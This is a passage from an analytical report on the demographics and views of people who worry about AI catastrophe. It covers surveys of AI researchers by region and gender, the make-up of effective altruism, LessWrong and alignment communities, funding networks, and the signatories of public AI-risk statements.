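Grace and colleagues also asked participants to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the median for each effect by the region where participants took their first degree. Medians don't have to add up to 100.

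| Effect on humanity | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Here all three groups gave the same median for the worst outcome. Researchers educated in Asia were more hopeful in general but no less worried about catastrophe. Polls of the public in parts of Asia also found a lot of both hope and nervousness about AI.

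Researchers educated in Asia also expected very capable AI to arrive 11 years earlier than other researchers did. This difference in timing does not imply a difference in fear, because a person can expect such AI soon and look forward to it.

These regional groups are based on where researchers studied, which is a poor substitute for ethnicity. A researcher who studied in Beijing counts as Asian even after working in California for 20 years, and a researcher born to Chinese immigrants counts as North American if they studied in Boston. "Asia" also combines countries whose publics differ a great deal, such as India and Japan. The published comparisons have no separate figures for Africa or Latin America, so they can't show whether researchers there are more or less worried than others.

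### Too few women to settle the question

There is much less evidence on gender. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded to their emails and 589 who hadn't. Only about one in ten were women, and women were 66 per cent as likely to take part as researchers in general. The women who took part tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, than the men.

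Taken at face value, this slightly supports the critics. It would mean that male researchers give more weight than their female colleagues to both extinction and utopia, which would fit Gebru and Torres's view that people who fear AGI and people who long for it share much of the same vision. But the comparison seems to use the sample of 369 respondents, which would have included fewer than 40 women, so a handful of unusual answers could have produced the result.

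The shortage of women has little effect on how well the survey measures the profession's views. Suppose that 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If women made up 7 per cent of respondents but 10 per cent of the profession, correcting for this would lower the overall share by about half a point. If the profession were half female and the same difference of opinion held, the share would fall from about 44 per cent to between 37 and 38 per cent. The survey's median of 5 per cent is in practice close to the median among men, so it can't show whether women in AI share men's worry.

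Pew Research Center asked whose views influence AI in a 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public. Its *Views of men, White adults are seen as relatively well-represented* reports that respondents thought the design of AI took more account of the views of men and white adults than of other groups. This finding is about whose views are represented, not about who is concerned about AI.

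### Who answers these surveys

Most of the researchers these teams contacted didn't reply, so the results could be misleading if worried people were keener to take part. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran it, report 7.6 per cent, a figure that appears to count everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys and for not explaining clearly how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, so it isn't neutral, but a lower response rate leaves more room for bias.

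Its own survey has attracted similar complaints. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. If the researchers who publish there are more often women, or more sceptical of extinction risk, leaving them out would affect both the headline estimate and any comparison by gender. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation, and guessed that junior people and those keen to be heard would be more likely to accept.

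The check on non-respondents partly supports her. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as researchers in general, and those in industry were 61 per cent as likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, nevertheless describes most groups as responding at similar rates. Researchers in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to take part. Because researchers educated there gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction, a representative survey might have found slightly more concern.

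Critics may also object that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a great deal of AI safety research, paid for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts answers that much of the funding went to participants, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

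The best evidence that committed worriers do not account for the survey's headline estimate comes from participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent among those who had thought about these effects a lot. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

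Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either. The same paper contrasts two computer scientists who know the debate well. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Both are men with long careers in the field, so gender doesn't explain their disagreement.

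## Who works on AI safety and who signs the public statements

Most AI safety researchers are men, and many come from communities that are mostly white and Western. The critics are largely right on this point, though AI research as a whole is also heavily male.

Nobody has a full list of the people who work on AI safety. The available figures come from volunteers who answered online questionnaires and from one training programme, and they cover different groups.

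### Effective altruists and LessWrong readers

The largest survey covers effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money or careers can do the most good. The movement has supplied AI safety with many of its researchers and much of its funding. Organisers recruited people through open calls such as *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, and 2,078 took part. Nobody knows how many people belong to the movement, so the survey has no response rate. The survey team suspects that less committed members are less likely to answer.

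Among the 1,916 people who gave their gender, 69 per cent were men, 26 per cent were women and 5 per cent described themselves in another way. The share of women has stayed between 22 and 30 per cent since 2014. Three-quarters of those who gave their race were white and about a tenth were Asian. The share of white people fell from 83 per cent in 2018 to 75 per cent in 2024.

The survey had no question about income, so it can't show whether respondents are wealthy. Among the 1,652 who named a university they had attended, almost 30 per cent had gone to one ranked in the world's top 25. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common answers, partly because effective altruists have recruited heavily at such universities. Degrees like these suggest a privileged group, though the median respondent was only 31 and nearly a quarter were students.

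Seventy per cent of respondents described themselves as left-leaning and 4.5 per cent as right-leaning. This fits the older finding that white men with egalitarian views see more danger than white men with hierarchical views.

Effective altruists are an imperfect stand-in for people who work on AI safety, because many work on global poverty or animal welfare instead. In early 2024, a technology company asked about 250 effective altruists to rate how promising various causes were on a five-point scale. AI risk averaged 3.84, lower than global health and animal welfare. The respondents had expected other effective altruists to rate AI risk higher, at 4.43.

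The online forum LessWrong is closer to the subject because its members have argued about dangerous AI for years. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 148 of the 179 people who gave their race, or 83 per cent, were white and not Hispanic. Twelve were East Asian or from the Indian subcontinent. Of the 186 who gave a country, 95 chose the United States, and at least 77 per cent chose the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany or New Zealand. The sample is small, and people who read the forum don't necessarily work on AI.

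### Alignment researchers and trainees

The technology company also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It advertised the survey on two forums and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Most respondents were under 30, about 80 per cent had funding for their work, and 18 per cent led or helped to lead an organisation.

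One forum user suspected that the survey had mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. The company replied that respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. The survey therefore reached some established organisations, but the respondents may not have been typical of the staff there. The survey also left out managers, recruiters and policy specialists. This omission matters because women in effective altruism are more likely than men to plan careers in running organisations, building communities or communication, and less likely to plan careers in research.

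MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has published the ratio of men to women among its applicants, participants (called scholars) and mentors. The table converts every figure to the share who are women, leaving out other genders. The last two rows are base rates from the UCL and AI Impacts surveys.

| Group | Number of people | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
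| Effective altruists, 2024 | 1,822 | 28 |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | 10 |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | not given | 8 |
| MATS scholars, winter 2023–24 | not given | 20 |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | not given | 18 |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | not given | 28 |
| AI researchers who answered UCL, 2024 | 4,260 | 18 |
| AI authors whose details AI Impacts looked up, 2023 | 958 | about 10 |

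In winter 2023–24, women made up a slightly larger share of the programme's scholars than of its applicants, so its selection doesn't seem to have made the gender imbalance worse. The mentors were much more male than the scholars. The mentors may have entered the field when it had fewer women, or women may be less likely to stay in the field and reach senior positions. One winter's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

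### How much of the gender gap comes from AI safety itself?

Women are about half of the world's population and about 10 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed, a gap of 40 percentage points. If women are 18 per cent of AI researchers, the UCL figure, then 32 of those points already exist in the wider profession and 8 are specific to alignment research. If they are 10 per cent, the share AI Impacts found among authors at leading conferences, then the whole gap already exists in the wider profession.

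Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 8 points. In a random sample of 125 people from a profession that was 18 per cent female, we would expect 22 or 23 women. The survey had about 12 or 13. The margin of error on its 10 per cent is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 125) ≈ 0.053

That gives a range of about 5 to 15 per cent, which includes the lower base rate but not the higher one. However, both the alignment researchers and UCL's respondents chose to take part, and a modest difference in who volunteered could explain the whole 8-point gap.

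The MATS figures are also inconclusive. Its scholars were about as likely to be women as the researchers in UCL's sample, while the share of women among its mentors was closer to that among the conference authors. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI safety research is about as male as AI research in general, or slightly more so. It doesn't suggest that worry about catastrophe attracts unusually many men.

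Gender differences within AI safety also follow those in the disciplines it recruits from. Among 719 people who applied to two later rounds of MATS and gave their gender, men were especially likely to want to work on mechanistic interpretability (analysing a model's internals mathematically to find out how it works), and women on AI governance. By the programme's rough estimates, software engineering and physics are about 80 per cent male, and the humanities about 60 per cent female. Counting only technical researchers will therefore make the field look more male than a count that includes policy work.

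Critics who care about who speaks for humanity see a profession that is 82 or 90 per cent male as part of the problem rather than an excuse for it. The imbalance could also affect which problems researchers choose. In the technology company's survey, female alignment researchers were less inclined than male ones to think in terms of controlling AI, and more inclined to think in terms of coexisting with it. But the sample included only a dozen or so women, so a few individuals could have produced that difference.

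### Race and country

AI safety may differ more from the rest of AI in race and national background than in gender. Many AI researchers grew up in China or India, but about 7 per cent of the LessWrong respondents who gave their race, and about 10 per cent of effective altruists, were of Asian background. Both figures are almost certainly well below the share among AI researchers.

The communities are less unusual when compared with the countries their members live in. In the 2021 census, 82 per cent of people in England and Wales were white, and in the 2020 American census, about 58 per cent were white and not Hispanic. If LessWrong's American respondents matched their country and 90 per cent of the others were white, the whole group would be about 74 per cent white. The actual figure was 83 per cent, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The forum's members therefore seem to be somewhat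 whiter than we would expect from their home countries, but most of the imbalance comes from which countries they live in.

These figures describe the communities around AI safety rather than its workforce. A Chinese researcher who works on alignment at a university in Beijing or Boston may never have read LessWrong, and so wouldn't appear in a survey of its readers. The alignment survey has the same weakness, because it also recruited on forums. Surveys advertised on English-language forums will tend to make the field look more Western and more closely connected than it is.

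### Money and networks

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how the community grew. It treats people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It describes four activities that hold this group together: building a community through online forums and career advice, forecasting the future of AI, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

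Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student in the United States who joins a university club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job building large language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads papers on making such models safer, which are posted on the same forums. At each step, the community supplies the student with reading, friends and ideas about what to do next.

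This process could reproduce a community's demographics without anyone meaning to exclude people. A student at Oxford is more likely to find such a club than a student at a small university in Ghana or Ohio. People who don't read the forums may never hear that a fellowship exists. A high share of effective altruists attended top universities, which fits this explanation, though other elite professions also recruit from those universities.

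In 2022, a great deal of new money arrived through the Future Fund, a grant-making body that Sam Bankman-Fried set up with profits from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues chose their subject because a tight-knit and well-placed community was suddenly getting so much capital. They wondered whether the community would still exist a year later, but by 2024 it was bigger than ever.

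Some of the money went to outsiders. Ahmed described computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to take a term off from teaching and saw the money as an ordinary research grant. She sees this as a way for an ideology to spread without scrutiny. The funding also brought in people who didn't share the movement's beliefs, so the field may have become less uniform as it grew. Other people told her they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community.

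Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper, described the process to Hendrix as a funnel that pulls scientists and policy specialists towards one ideology. He said that effective altruist and longtermist organisations spend $10 million a year on fellowships for people who work in the US Congress, and asked how many other views might be heard without that spending. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about grants and government posts.

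The funding also reflects the priorities of a few donors more than those of ordinary effective altruists. In the technology company's survey, spending across causes matched members' guesses about what other members wanted more closely than it matched their own preferences. The company suggested that large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, put more weight on existential risk than most of the movement does. This is probably the strongest evidence for the critics' view that a few wealthy people set the agenda, though it concerns the wealth of the donors, not of the researchers they pay.

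AI safety researchers also work largely apart from researchers who study AI's present harms. An analysis presented at a 2026 conference found that about 83 per cent of co-authorship links among AI safety and AI ethics researchers were between people in the same field. That share would be about half if the two fields were the same size and researchers chose co-authors at random. But most academics collaborate mainly within their own field, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same measure for two other neighbouring fields.

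Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a more sympathetic account of the separation. Researchers who worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside academia, and so avoided some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

### Safety work outside the West

Several organisations outside the West work on the dangers of advanced AI. They include the Beijing centre that surveyed Chinese opinion on the pause letter, Concordia AI (also in Beijing), and the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains African researchers. A handful of organisations can't show how common interest in the subject is outside the West.

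Many groups in poorer countries are very small. Advice for founders in low- and middle-income countries is to start small, for example by training a few colleagues, and to get early feedback from someone more experienced. Some people in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo draft policy frameworks and run AI literacy courses without a salary, institutional support or contacts among funders, according to advocates for AI governance work there. If so, a count of paid staff would understate how much work people outside the West do, because they receive less of the funding.

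### Attempts to widen recruitment

Effective altruists have tried for years to recruit a wider range of people. A mentoring programme for women and non-binary people reached more than 500 people in its first two years. In one round, 40 per cent of the 120 mentees were people of colour, and participants came from countries including Ghana, India, the Philippines, Brazil and Mexico. The most popular interest was emerging technologies, a category that would normally include AI. These figures show that women and people of colour will come forward when invited, but they don't show whether the mentoring led to jobs in AI safety.

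The overall share of women in the effective altruism (EA) movement has barely changed. Women were 27 per cent of respondents in the 2020 EA Survey, 29 per cent in 2022 and 26 per cent in 2024. About 1,300 fewer people answered the gender question in 2024 than in 2022, so the latest fall may partly reflect who stopped responding.

Recent members are more likely to be women than long-standing members. This could mean that recruitment has improved, but it would also happen if women left sooner than men. Suppose that 35 per cent of new members were women every year and that women left at twice the rate of men. Each intake would become more male over time, so the newest would have the highest share of women even though recruitment had not changed. The overall share of women has stayed flat, which makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

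Women's share of MATS applicants rose from 18 to 28 per cent between two consecutive rounds, which is the clearest sign of change. The published ratios don't explain the rise. MATS may have advertised in different places or attracted more applicants interested in governance, or more women may have become interested in AI safety generally.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that broadening its base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. In the polls, Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely than white Americans to be very concerned about extinction, which suggests that potential supporters exist. But hardly anyone ranks AI among their top political issues, so telling people about the danger would not be enough to recruit them.

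### Why people signed the pause letter

Most people encounter the AI safety debate through public letters rather than research. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Public attention focused on a few signatories, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the other signatories why they had signed. The two students wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it has not gone through peer review. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven (26 per cent) replied, and 21 of them gave interviews.

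Hardly any of these signatories expected a pause. They signed to attract the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. Some disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another had not read all of it.

According to Struckman and Kupiec, most of them did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. They worried about misinformation, people becoming attached to chatbots, criminals, job losses, the concentration of power, damage to the environment and what Struckman and Kupiec call "AI colonialism". These concerns overlap heavily with the present harms that critics say talk of extinction distracts from.

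A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel argued that nobody should build powerful AI if there were even a 1 per cent chance of it wiping out humanity, and thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed the same statement, wanted regulators to be able to inspect AI companies' data and training methods, but didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

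The interviewees worked on five continents and included a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. But Struckman and Kupiec's sample was not representative, and they do not break it down by race or gender. People with strong reasons for signing may have been more willing to reply. Still, the interviews show that a signature on the pause letter is weak evidence that the signatory feared extinction, so counting the letter's male or Western signatories would not accurately show who holds that fear.

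### Who organisers ask to sign

The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry and collected their signatures weeks before it published the letter. Famous signatories make journalists more likely to cover a letter and officials more likely to read it, so organisers have good reason to seek them out ahead of lesser-known people who are more worried.

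This selection can make a list very male even if men and women worry equally. If organisers invite 450 eminent men and 50 eminent women in science, and 60 per cent of each group sign, the list will have 270 men and 30 women. It will be 90 per cent male, which would look like evidence that men worry more.

To learn who is more willing to sign, we need to compare the signatories with everyone the organisers approached. In the same example, a list that was 95 per cent male would suggest that women were less willing, because only about 14 of the 50 women (28 per cent) would have signed, compared with 60 per cent of the men. The published lists include only people who signed, so we can't make this comparison from them.

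The same problem affects comparisons between countries. An organiser in California knows more scientists at Stanford than in São Paulo and writes to them in English. Someone in China may also have political reasons to avoid an American campaign, whatever they think of the danger.

The extinction statement of May 2023 is better evidence of worry about catastrophe than the pause letter, because it makes only one claim. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University also signed. Their signatures show that the concern had reached senior scientists in China, but they don't make the list representative of the world.

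The prominence of executives on that list supports the critics' complaint about power. Three of the people warning about extinction ran companies building the technology. Their presence gave the statement authority, but also gave critics reason to suspect that the companies wanted to influence how governments regulated them.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. This time the organisers looked well beyond computer science, and the signatories had a much wider range of politics and professions than a group of AI researchers could. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; and Mary Robinson, a former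 president of Ireland and former chair of The Elders. The best-known signatories were still people whom journalists already wanted to quote. Members of the public could also sign, but few newspapers would report their signatures.
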